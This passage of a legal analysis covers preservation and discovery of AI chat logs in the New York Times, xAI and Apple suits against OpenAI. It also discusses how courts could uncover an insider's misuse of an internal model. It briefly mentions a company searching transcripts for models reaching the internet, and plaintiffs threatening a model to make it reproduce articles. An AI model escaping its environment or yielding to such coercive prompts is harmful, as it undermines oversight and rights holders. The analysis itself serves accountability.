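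Judges have not settled on one test for ordering preservation. In *Treppel v. Biovail* (2006), a New York magistrate judge required some showing that the documents at risk were relevant. In a 2010 case about Chevron, Judge Lewis Kaplan wrote that courts should not normally order preservation without "some substantial basis for believing that it would serve a useful purpose". Some other courts weigh how likely the evidence is to be lost, how much its loss would hurt the party asking, and whether the other side can preserve it. OpenAI relied on *Treppel* and the Chevron decision, and whether the plaintiffs had a "substantial basis" became the main dispute over the ChatGPT order.

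### The January refusal and the May order

After the exchange of letters in early 2024, OpenAI kept deleting conversations as usual. It says The Times never answered its February letter and did not object until December, although the plaintiffs' exhibits include an email that The Times sent OpenAI on 5 March 2024.

On 13 January 2025 the plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. OpenAI replied that it had no tool for picking out only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work. At a conference on 22 January, Wang refused to order what she called "wholesale preservation", but she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion. She wanted to hear "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI mentioned users' preferences and the many privacy laws around the world that provide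 for deletion, but did not identify one that prevented it from setting the data aside.

In May, the plaintiffs submitted figures on how many conversations had been deleted. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", from then until she decided otherwise. This applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang explained that OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep this data without an order. She also noted that the January discussion had focused on the billions of conversations OpenAI retained, but that the number deleted now appeared significant in light of the new figures.

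The judge issued the order one day after the plaintiffs' letter reached the public docket, before OpenAI had answered it. In a letter dated 14 May, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider. It denied the plaintiffs' suggestion that it had deleted data in response to events in the lawsuit, and said it had only followed long-standing policies it had disclosed to their lawyers 14 months earlier. The public version of the letter blacks out OpenAI's explanation for the deletion figures, so outsiders can't judge it.

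Wang's *Order* (2025) of 16 May rejected the request because OpenAI had offered no facts or law she had not already considered. But she said the relevance of the deleted chats and the burden of keeping them were still open questions, and invited proposals for answering them. The preservation order therefore kept the evidence available while the court investigated. Wang had not found that the deleted chats contained more infringement than the others, or that OpenAI had deleted them to hide it.

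At a hearing on 27 May, Wang adopted OpenAI's proposal to draw and compare two random, anonymised samples of conversations. One would come from those OpenAI normally keeps, and the other would also include those it would normally have deleted. If copied articles turned up more often in the wider sample, deletion was distorting the evidence. She kept the order in force in the meantime.

On 3 June, OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the order to District Judge Sidney Stein, who could overturn it only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. Stein heard argument on 26 June and rejected the objection the same day. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Under that standard, he did not have to decide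 whether he would have drawn the inference himself.

### What OpenAI stored and which products were exempt

OpenAI keeps recent conversations in what its lawyers and the plaintiffs call 30-day tables, which its staff can search. After that it either deletes a conversation or compresses it and moves it to long-term storage. Compressed data is cheaper to keep, but nobody can search the text without first decompressing it. OpenAI told Wang in May 2025 that a search of the full archive would cover more than 60 billion conversations. It said that even if it decompressed them, at a cost redacted from the public version of its brief, it would have no workable way to find all the publishers' articles. It could run simple text searches over the most recent 30 days.

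A company can preserve a record in a form that makes it very hard to use. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI compressed logs at least 24 times after The Times sued, tens of billions of logs in all. They also allege that OpenAI had undisclosed search tools and kept deleting logs after the May order. OpenAI accuses them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

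To comply with the order to "segregate" the conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, OpenAI put them in a separate legal hold database. This kept the deleted chats away from the staff who run the product and let the parties compare them with ordinary chats. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open the database, and only to meet legal obligations.

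The order's wording covered all output logs, but in practice it applied to fewer. At the May hearing Wang confirmed that ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, was exempt. OpenAI says she also limited the order to what it had already managed to preserve, which was the text of consumer chats and of traffic through its API, the connection outside developers use to build its models into their own software. The table combines that account with what OpenAI told its customers.

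| Product | Normal retention | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats also go within 30 days | OpenAI had to keep deleted and temporary chats |
| ChatGPT Team | As above, with each user in control | OpenAI told customers that it applied |
| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs | OpenAI had to keep logs beyond 30 days |
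| API with Zero Data Retention | OpenAI never logs the content | None, because nothing existed to keep |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days | Exempt |

The order originally had no geographic exemptions, so it applied equally to users in Paris and New York who deleted chats in June 2025.

### Did deleted chats hide infringement?

In January, Wang had described the plaintiffs' theory as a hypothetical in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. The conversations that prove the plaintiffs' case would then be the most likely to be deleted.

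OpenAI's main answer was that it already held tens of billions of conversations, far more than any expert could read, so the parties would have to work from a sample anyway. This answer fails if users who copied articles deleted their chats more often than others did, because a larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for the missing chats. If users deleted 10% of conversations, and a deleted conversation were five times as likely as a retained one to contain a copied article, the rate of copying across all conversations would be 1.4 times the rate among the retained ones (0.9 + 0.1 × 5). Even a large sample of retained chats would then understate the overall rate by more than a quarter.

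OpenAI had a better point when it said that nobody had shown any such difference between deleted and retained chats. The plaintiffs' examples of copied articles came from their own experiments, some of which involved threatening the model with thermonuclear war or the death of a kitten. A lawyer for The Times had conceded in 2024 that its examples did not represent average use. People also delete chats about their health, money and relationships, and there is no reason to think these contain more newspaper articles than other chats. If most deleted chats are of this kind, they might even contain less copying than the rest.

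The plaintiffs could hardly have proved what was in conversations that OpenAI had already deleted, though, and only OpenAI could run the comparison. To a limited extent, they faced the same problem as someone trying to plead a claim about secret misuse. Temporary preservation was a sensible response because it let the court test the theory without first assuming it was true.

OpenAI also pointed out that, by the plaintiffs' own estimate, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant. But 0.006% of 60 billion conversations is 3.6 million, which would matter a good deal in a copyright case where each copied article might count.

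The theory that users were deleting logs to cover their tracks was much weaker for the API, as OpenAI argued. API customers can't selectively delete their logs from OpenAI's 30-day store, and few developers would build software just to read one newspaper without paying. But OpenAI normally deletes all API logs after 30 days, so without an order, no older logs would have been left to sample. The case for keeping API logs therefore depended more on the total loss of that evidence than on users hiding what they had done.

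The public still does not know whether Wang's suspicion was correct. In September, Whitford (2025) reported in *OpenAI, news outlets at loggerheads over ChatGPT sampling in US copyright case* that the results of the comparison were largely redacted and that the two sides were still arguing. The comparison also had an unavoidable flaw, because the order attracted wide publicity and users who learned that deletion no longer worked might have stopped using ChatGPT to copy articles.

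### Privacy, cost and conflicting law

OpenAI had a serious privacy argument against the demand to preserve deleted conversations. Hundreds of millions of people unconnected to the lawsuit had used ChatGPT for budgets, wedding vows and worries about their families, and many had deleted those conversations because OpenAI told them they could. OpenAI compared the demand to barring all Gmail users from deleting emails in case some had pasted in an article.

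It cited two earlier cases about user data. In *Gonzales v. Google* (2006), a judge expressed concern about what people's search queries would reveal and refused to make Google give the text of those queries to the government. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), a New York judge refused to give Viacom access to users' private videos, but ordered YouTube to hand over its records of who had watched what. Both cases were about giving data to an opponent, while Wang had only ordered OpenAI to keep its own data.

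Storing data still carries risks. Hackers can steal it, prosecutors or other litigants can demand it, and a court that orders a company to preserve it may then order the company to hand it over. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. Users who delete chats want them gone, and may not be reassured that only a few people at OpenAI can open them.

OpenAI's published policy promises users that it will remove deleted chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. According to Ars Technica's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, Stein suggested at the June hearing that the user agreement already allowed OpenAI to retain data for a legal process, as it was then doing. Few users will have read that clause, so the order may well have upset their expectations, but it did not make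 OpenAI break its contract with them.

OpenAI's argument about cost is harder to assess because the figures are redacted in the public filings. The company said that saving every conversation on every product would take months of engineering and require it to rebuild parts of its data systems. In a brief quoted by MediaPost, the plaintiffs called the burden overstated because OpenAI already stored tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business. Within days of the order, OpenAI had begun saving the text of consumer and API conversations. Wang asked for no more than that, so nobody had to determine what full compliance would cost.

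The programmer Simon Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a massive commercial disadvantage, because paying API customers might switch to a provider whose data retention promises no court had overridden.

The European Union's data protection rules give people a right to have their data erased, except when someone needs the data to establish or defend a legal claim. How far this exception covers a lawsuit in New York is debatable. American judges can order a company to act even if foreign law forbids it, although they are supposed to weigh the foreign country's interests first. OpenAI told its users that the demand did not align with its privacy standards, but did not say that compliance broke European law.

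### The users who tried to intervene

ChatGPT users had an interest in the order but were not parties to the case. Spark Innovations, a company that used ChatGPT, asked in May to join the lawsuit only to object to the storage of its confidential business information. Wang denied the request on procedural grounds. Aidan Hunt, an individual user, asked to join in June and called the order a programme of mass surveillance. Wang rejected his request too, and wrote that ordering a private company to keep its own data for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance.

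Hunt's comparison was exaggerated, since no official was reading his chats, but users had no independent representation. OpenAI argued at length for their privacy, but it was also the defendant, and deleted chats could not be used against it, so a judge could reasonably discount its arguments. Wang could have appointed a neutral lawyer to represent users, but she appears not to have done so.

### The end of the order

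On 9 October 2025, the Southern District of New York approved terms negotiated by the two sides in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The terms ended OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats, effective 26 September, about four and a half months after the duty began. This allowed OpenAI to return to its normal deletion schedule.

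OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already segregated, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The original order had no such regional exemption. In an October update, OpenAI described the remaining data as user data from April to September 2025. Some of the data predates the May order, presumably because chats that users had deleted in the preceding weeks were still in the 30-day tables when the order arrived.

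The agreement also required OpenAI to keep saving new conversations from accounts linked to 89 internet domains that the publishers had chosen, wherever the users were. Most of the domains belong to small news sites, such as nynewsdaily.org. This targeted hold on future conversations replaced months of keeping everything. OpenAI had proposed something similar in May, when it offered to preserve the chats of particular users if the plaintiffs could give it a reason to suspect them. The agreement did not change OpenAI's ordinary duty to preserve evidence, so the end of the order did not settle whether the company should have been saving more since 2023.

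### Would the reasoning cover staff use of internal models?

The order did not require OpenAI to preserve records of how its own staff used unreleased models. The phrase "all output log data" could literally include those records, but the parties and the judge had discussed only customers' conversations, and after the May hearing the order covered consumer ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI could therefore continue deleting what staff typed into experimental models through internal tools.

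Most of Wang's reasoning would apply more strongly in a lawsuit about an insider's misuse of a model. The insider's prompts would clearly be relevant. Wang's hypothetical user learned of the lawsuit from the news, but a senior insider might be among the first to see the preservation letter and, unlike a customer, might be able to shorten the retention period for the whole company.

The objections would be weaker too. Employees usually have less expectation of privacy on their employer's systems, and the company has not promised the public that it will delete their work. The volume is large, but the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for cases of models reaching the internet come to less than 1% of the 60 billion conversations in OpenAI's archive. A company would probably object that the transcripts contain trade secrets and security weaknesses, but that is a better argument against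 giving them to an opponent than against keeping them. The plaintiff would still need to show a substantial basis for thinking the records mattered, which might take little more than a credible witness or a suspicious entry in a rival's server logs.

A plaintiff would have more trouble with the period before a lawsuit was in prospect. If only the insider knows about the misuse, nobody else at the company has reason to anticipate a suit, and routine deletion can lawfully continue. A court might treat the insider's knowledge as the company's. Scheindlin did something similar when she relied on the fears of a lawsuit among Zubulake's managers. But many courts make an exception for someone who acts entirely against the company's interests. The company might therefore have a duty to preserve records if an executive breaks into a competitor's systems for its benefit, but might not if the executive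 plots against its board.

A hold also cannot preserve a record that the company never made. The May order did not affect OpenAI's Zero Data Retention customers because OpenAI had no data of theirs to keep, and a hold would likewise miss the activity of an internal team that had switched off its logging. Judges can sometimes require a company to start keeping records. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a file-sharing site whose servers held details of each user's request briefly in memory but did not save them. A magistrate judge in California found that saving them would not be an undue burden and ordered the site to start. A similar order could make an AI company switch on logging for an internal model, but the logs would capture only what staff did afterwards, and an insider who knew about the logging would be careful.

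The copyright case produced one dispute about staff use of AI, and it concerned staff at The Times rather than OpenAI. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* accuses the newspaper of secretly deleting evidence of its extensive internal use of OpenAI's models, and says that this was undisputed in court. This is an opposing party's account, and the court refused to make The Times produce logs of its own AI use. OpenAI did not have a complete copy of the conversations either, because the contract The Times signed when it became a customer in June 2023 prevented OpenAI from keeping some of them.

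A plaintiff who suspected misuse would also have to move faster than the publishers did. Their first motion came in January 2025, 120 days before the order in May. A company that kept staff logs for only 30 days would have deleted four successive sets in that time. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes without hearing from the other side, but the plaintiff would need to know which logs to ask the judge to save.

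## Compelling production of records that a company resists handing over

After a company being sued has stopped deleting records, the plaintiff still has to obtain them. The company first decides what to hand over. If it withholds something, the plaintiff has to notice, negotiate and perhaps persuade a judge to order the company to produce it. The news publishers suing OpenAI asked for ChatGPT logs in May 2024, and OpenAI was still contesting the terms in January 2026.

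### From request to court order

A party seeking records normally starts by sending the company a written request under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, describing the documents or data it wants. The request can cover anything in the company's "possession, custody, or control", and the company has 30 days to respond. If the company objects, it must give specific reasons and state whether it is withholding anything because of them, so that the other party knows there is something to challenge. This disclosure depends on the company's lawyers, who may know only what the staff have told them.

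The two sides then have to try to settle their differences, and they often do, for instance by agreeing to search fewer people's files. If they fail, the party that wants the records can file a motion to compel under Rule 37. The judge must treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer, and the losing side normally pays the other's legal costs for the motion unless its position was reasonable. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray's *Order* (2026) of 22 January requires the party resisting a request to show that the material is irrelevant or otherwise objectionable. Ray issued it in a Texas lawsuit in which Elon Musk's companies X and xAI accuse Apple and OpenAI of shutting out competitors by making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone.

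A party that loses before a magistrate judge has 14 days to object to the district judge, who can change the ruling only for a clear error or a mistake of law. Most close rulings therefore stand. eDiscovery Today's *Order is "Clearly Erroneous"* (2026) describes an exception, in which Judge Stein threw out a separate ruling by Judge Wang against OpenAI, on attorney-client privilege. An objection doesn't automatically suspend a ruling, and Wang refused to pause her order on the ChatGPT logs while Stein considered the objection. Appeals courts rarely hear discovery disputes before a case ends, so the district judge's decision is usually final.

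### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26(b)(1) allows discovery of material that is relevant to a party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless the material is privileged.

The standard for relevance is low, and as Ray noted, a document need not prove or disprove anything by itself to meet it. But relevance depends on the claims in the suit, so the same record can be relevant in one case and irrelevant in another. An executive's prompts to an unreleased model would be relevant if a rival alleged that the executive had used the model to break into the rival's servers, but almost certainly irrelevant to a claim that the company trained its models on newspaper articles.

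The judge assesses proportionality by considering six factors: the importance of the issues at stake, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. Most of these would favour a plaintiff suing over an insider's misuse of a model. The company would hold nearly all the evidence, and a frontier developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't afford to search for it. The amount in dispute might be modest, though, if the insider gained influence but did little financial damage.

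The company's best argument would be the burden of checking internal transcripts for trade secrets and security weaknesses before an opponent sees them. This argument is strong against a request for all employees' transcripts, but much weaker against a request for six weeks of one person's transcripts.

Ray's January order is an example of how a judge might treat such sensitive material. X and xAI wanted to use OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could also have integrated xAI's Grok into the iPhone. OpenAI had already produced technical documents about the relevant interfaces and offered to agree that neither side would use source code as evidence. Ray found the code irrelevant. He added that even if it had been relevant, he would have expected the plaintiffs to try less sensitive sources first.

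Someone seeking transcripts of an internal model should expect a similar answer. They could first request the access and approval records, which are less sensitive and would help identify whose transcripts to request next.

### How lawyers search a company's records

For emails, messages and documents, the company normally proposes custodians, the people whose files it will search, and the parties then agree on search terms. Ray's *Order* (2026) of 13 May explains that a party who wants to add a custodian must show that the person has "unique relevant evidence not already produced". For a senior executive, the party can do this by showing that the person was a key decision-maker. Ray added Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, but refused to add Tim Cook, its chief executive, because the plaintiffs could not explain what Cook's files would contain that Federighi's would not.

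This test could protect a senior insider. Plaintiffs can often show that a chief executive approved a deal, because other people's emails mention it. It is harder to show that an executive secretly ran an agent, because the only mention of it may be in the executive's own files. Search terms have a similar weakness, because an opponent can't search for a project's codename without knowing it.

Ray ordered X and xAI to produce relevant messages from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email accounts, although Tesla and SpaceX were not parties to the suit. District Judge Mark Pittman upheld the order. According to 9to5Mac, he noted that xAI's finance chief had sent company updates to Musk's SpaceX address, and ruled that a chief executive's use of an outside account for company business does not shield the documents from discovery.

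When a company fears that copies of its records will leak, lawyers and experts can inspect the records in a controlled room or on a locked-down computer, without internet access and with limits on what they may copy. Companies often insist on this for source code. The news publishers accepted a remote version of this arrangement for the ChatGPT logs. It would also suit transcripts from an unreleased model.

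A party can also question the company itself. Under Rule 30(b)(6), the party lists topics, and the company must choose a representative and prepare that person to testify to what the company knows about them. This helps an outsider who doesn't know who runs the logging system or how long it keeps data. But even a diligent representative can't report what only an insider knows, and a poorly prepared one can waste the opportunity. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that OpenAI's representative, Vinnie Monaco, had not been "sufficiently or properly prepared", in a ruling quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. She also found that the pattern of objections and his resulting answers had frustrated the questioning.

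A forensic image is a complete copy of a device's storage. It can include deleted files that have not been overwritten and traces of when somebody opened, copied or erased a file. Judges are more cautious about ordering images than documents because a laptop or phone holds a lot of private material unrelated to the case.

If there are too many records to search or read, the parties may settle for a random sample. The publishers and OpenAI agreed to do this with the ChatGPT logs, but they turned out to disagree about what would happen to the sample afterward.

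### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

In May 2024 the publishers requested logs "related to" their content. OpenAI could not readily search its compressed archive, so both sides accepted that they would need a sample, then spent a year arguing about its size. In May 2025 the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million, and in August sent OpenAI a list of the conversations they had selected.

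The sample covered consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI began decompressing the conversations and removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

On 14 October 2025, the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to producing the entire sample. OpenAI answered that it would produce only the conversations relevant to their claims. The publishers filed a motion to compel the next day and accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement. OpenAI maintained that it had offered 20 million conversations for the parties to search and had never promised to hand them all over. Wang later questioned why OpenAI would de-identify all 20 million if it had meant to produce only a few. OpenAI replied that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content.

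In its December brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) described the alternative it had proposed on 30 October. Software would look for n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words, that appeared in both a conversation and a publisher's article. OpenAI would use this search, together with keyword searches, to find and produce the conversations that might contain copied text. For the rest, it would provide statistics from classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type without a person reading them. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant copying. On those figures, OpenAI would have produced between 200 and 1,200 of the 20 million conversations and withheld the rest.

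On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million records. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the protective order and de-identification did not adequately protect its users. She also cited *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a sample of 5 million records.

OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter of 14 November that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample in *Concord*, so the California judge never had to decide whether to compel its production. The distinction was fair but somewhat awkward for OpenAI, whose lawyer had told Wang in May that *Concord* was the "most pertinent and relevant" case on sampling. The News Plaintiffs (2025) reminded her of that statement.

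In an order dated 2 December, Wang declined to reconsider and gave fuller reasons. OpenAI's defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. The defence relies partly on the many uses of ChatGPT that have nothing to do with newspapers, so conversations without copied text are also relevant. At a conference on 4 December, Wang directed OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors who were also suing it.

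Wang was right that OpenAI could not argue that most ChatGPT use was harmless and then expect its opponents to accept its own statistics about that use. N-gram matching would also miss a close paraphrase of an article, which might replace a visit to the newspaper's website just as well as a copy. But it is less clear that the publishers needed the text of every conversation. OpenAI could have produced every possible match and a random sample of 100,000 of the remaining conversations. The sample would have shown how common any broad type of use was to within about 0.3 percentage points, and OpenAI would have exposed only about 0.5% as many conversations as by producing them all.

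OpenAI argued that conversations can still be personal after names are removed. Its process for removing names was not designed to remove medical details, trading strategies or confidential source code. It cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 users. AOL had removed the users' names, but reporters at The New York Times identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI also complained that Wang had protected the newspaper's AI logs, which she had found irrelevant, while ordering the disclosure of 20 million conversations from people uninvolved in the case.

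OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court blocked the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls because the trial judge had not limited it to relevant ones. Stein rejected the comparison when he affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), he reasoned that the government had secretly recorded the callers, whereas ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. He thought the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order gave users enough protection. He also found that Wang had no duty to choose the least burdensome method of discovery, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

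The distinction explains why OpenAI lawfully had the conversations, but it does less to justify showing them to a newspaper's lawyers, which few users could have expected when they typed them. An employee who uses an internal model at work would have a weaker privacy claim than these users, and OpenAI lost even though it could rely on the users' claim.

Two months later, on 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more "reservoirs" of 78 million and 10 million logs, which increased the production more than fivefold. The same ruling gave the plaintiffs access to the journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the reservoirs as recently discovered. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from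 before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. They may therefore contain more copying than later conversations. Wang left the details of the handover, including safeguards for users, to a confidential settlement conference.

The Times sued on 27 December 2023, and Stein settled the dispute over access to the first 20 million logs 740 days later. The order for the other 88 million came more than 26 months after the suit was filed. Neither side appears to have announced when the plaintiffs received the data. These plaintiffs had expert lawyers and plenty of money, and they knew from the beginning that the logs existed. An insider using a model to take control of a company could finish well within two years.

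Some of the delay came from problems that would not arise in a suit about an insider. OpenAI had to decompress millions of conversations and protect the privacy of people outside the case, and the publishers said that de-identification alone had delayed production by about 90 days. A court that wanted one employee's transcripts would need the employee's name left in.

### Why a sample would probably miss an insider

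A random sample suits the publishers' claim because they want to know how often ChatGPT copies articles. If the true rate is 0.001%, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples, and the estimate would usually be within 14% of the true rate. At 0.006%, it should contain about 1,200, and the likely error falls to about 6%. A sample of 120 million would have reduced these errors by a factor of about 2.4, but the publishers could still measure the rate reasonably well with the 20 million they accepted.

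A random sample can easily miss one person's misconduct. Suppose a company holds 4 billion conversations, draws 20 million at random and finds no example of a particular kind of misuse. If a share *p* of all conversations involve that misuse, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or approximately e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/20,000,000, which means that about 600 of the 4 billion conversations could still involve that misuse.

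Suppose an insider held 200 sessions with a model, all of them in the archive. The table shows the chance of finding at least one, both in the hypothetical archive and in one of 60 billion conversations, roughly the size of the archive OpenAI described in 2025.

| Hypothetical random sample of 20 million | Archive of 4 billion | Archive of 60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the archive in the sample | 0.5% | 0.03% |
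| Misuse that could remain if the sample shows none (95% bound) | 600 conversations | 9,000 conversations |
| Expected number of the insider's 200 sessions in the sample | 1 | 0.07 |
| Chance that the sample misses all 200 | 37% | 94% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one | 60 million | 890 million |

Even these figures are too favourable to sampling. Whoever reads the insider's session might not recognise it, because one session out of 200 might look like ordinary programming, and de-identification would have removed the name that made it suspicious. The insider's sessions might also be missing from the archive, since an archive of consumer chats would not contain any use of an internal model.

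A search for everything under the insider's account would find all 200 sessions without sampling, as long as the logs had survived. But the plaintiff needs the insider's name, or at least a short list of people who had access to the model.

A plaintiff who cannot name a particular employee could ask the company to search all of its staff's sessions with that model. If 1,000 employees each held 20 sessions a day for 250 working days, that would be 5 million sessions, a quarter of the first sample that OpenAI had to hand over in the copyright case. Agents that launch other agents could raise the total much further. But software can screen very large collections, as Anthropic did when it ran a model over its unfiltered contractor chats. A judge could order a similar screening and let the plaintiff see only the sessions it flags. The difficult part would be agreeing on what to look for and making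 sure that the suspected insider's own team did not run the search.

### xAI's request for Jan Leike's files

X and xAI asked Ray to add Jan Leike as a custodian in the Texas case. Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, until he left for Anthropic in 2024. The plaintiffs argued that he had probably sent or received relevant documents. OpenAI called the request a fishing expedition and said that Leike had worked on a separate project and had nothing to do with putting ChatGPT on the iPhone.

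Ray agreed with OpenAI. In the ruling quoted in 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*, he wrote that Leike's documents would be relevant "only minimally, if they are relevant at all". He cited Leike's lack of involvement in the Apple project and the date of his departure.

The decision seems correct for an antitrust case about iPhones. It does not shield the files of safety researchers in general. If a plaintiff alleged that OpenAI had ignored warnings about an internal model, the head of the team that studied such risks would be an obvious custodian. But the ruling would hurt a plaintiff who hopes to find evidence of misuse while suing over something else. The plaintiff must connect a senior person to the events in the complaint, not just to sensitive work.

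The same plaintiffs also asked Apple for all documents about its internal policies on employees' use of chatbots, arguing that Apple had praised ChatGPT's safety in public while restricting its own staff. In his May order, Ray made Apple produce the policies but refused the rest of the request. He reasoned that a company might think a product the safest on the market and still want rules for its use. His ruling and Wang's refusal to order the Times to produce its AI logs suggest that judges are reluctant to order discovery about staff use of AI when it is a side issue.

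### Apple v. Liu

Staff use of AI is much more central in Apple's trade secrets suit against OpenAI. On 10 July 2026, Apple sued two former employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan, along with OpenAI and its hardware company io Products. According to Mendes (2026) in *Apple wins early access to OpenAI documents and employee testimony*, Apple alleges that Liu and Tan accessed or used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop consumer devices, and that the defendants improperly extracted more from Apple staff during job interviews.

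OpenAI disputes this in *Apple is getting this wrong*, saying that Apple employees contacted Liu after he left to ask for help finding information, and that Apple often fails to cut off former employees' access to its files. The court has not decided who is right.

A party normally can't demand documents until the two sides have met to plan discovery. Apple needed to show good cause for its request to start early. According to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026), Apple's lawyers relied on a forensic examination of Liu's MacBook, which they said showed that the company's secrets were in use and evidence was being destroyed.

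Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request for expedited discovery on 13 October, 95 days after Apple sued. He ordered the defendants to hand over forensic images they had already collected, the guides that OpenAI used to interview Apple candidates for its hardware group, and Liu's conversations since January with Alyssa Peng on the messaging app LINE. The defendants had 14 days to comply, or five for anything their lawyers had already gathered. Davila also allowed Apple to question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath, and to question corporate representatives on at least one topic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the order.

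Davila accepted some of the defendants' complaints, calling the requests "quite broad" and agreeing that complying would be onerous. He refused Apple's demand for all documents about OpenAI's research into metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer hardware, and postponed several others because they used the term "Apple Originated Information", which he found "amorphous". But he agreed that logs and metadata might disappear if Apple had to wait. He also gave weight to the fact that Apple had already supplied a preliminary list of the secrets it believed the defendants had taken.

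The following day, Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. Collecting these images preserves the evidence but does not by itself give Apple the right to read it.

Davila issued a second order on 27 October, after the parties had agreed on a narrower definition. InternetUA's *Apple отримала доступ до нових доказів у справі проти OpenAI* (2026) reports that Apple can obtain information about Liu's use of ChatGPT, Claude, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the agent OpenClaw and other AI services. This covers his personal and work devices and the associated accounts. Apple can also ask company representatives about OpenAI's work on batteries, power management and metal finishes where it relates to Apple's technology, although Davila had refused two weeks earlier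 to order production of every document on those subjects.

Records of how an OpenAI employee used ChatGPT and Codex at work are internal usage records, so the October order appears to be the closest an American court has come to making an AI developer produce the kind of evidence that would expose an insider's misuse of a model. The order also shows that such records are not off limits in principle.

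The order is a limited guide to a case about secret misuse. Apple mainly wants to know whether Liu put its files into these tools, and cares less about what the models did for him. The named tools are all publicly available. The phrase "other AI services" might cover an unreleased model, but nobody appears to have tested that. Davila also refused some of Apple's requests about OpenAI's own devices, accounts, and internal investigations. A plaintiff looking for misuse of an internal model would probably need those records.

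Apple succeeded where xAI had failed with Leike because it could connect a particular person to a particular file. Its expert concluded that Liu had used an Apple trade secret file in March 2026, while the defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform. Davila could let Apple see more without deciding between the experts. If an insider at an AI developer attacked another company's servers, that company might be able to make a similarly specific request if it traced the attack to an account at the developer, but not if it knew only that somebody there had misused something.

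Users' devices may matter as much as the company's servers. If a service deletes its logs after 30 days, a session from March would normally be gone before a complaint is filed in July. But the command-line version of Codex saves session transcripts on the user's machine by default, so a forensic image of that machine could contain prompts that the company no longer has.

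## Grounds on which a company can withhold records

A company can be entitled to withhold a relevant record even when producing it would be only a modest burden. Five grounds matter most for an AI developer. Two of them, trade secrets and privacy, seldom keep a record from an opponent entirely, and mainly affect who may read it and under what conditions. Two others, attorney-client privilege and the state secrets privilege, can keep it out of the case permanently.

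| Ground | What it covers | Who can raise it | What can overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney-client privilege | Confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice | The client, here usually the company | Waiver; use of the lawyer for a crime or fraud; occasionally a shareholder's good cause |
| Work product | Material prepared because of expected litigation | The party or its lawyers | Substantial need, though rarely for a lawyer's opinions; waiver; crime or fraud |
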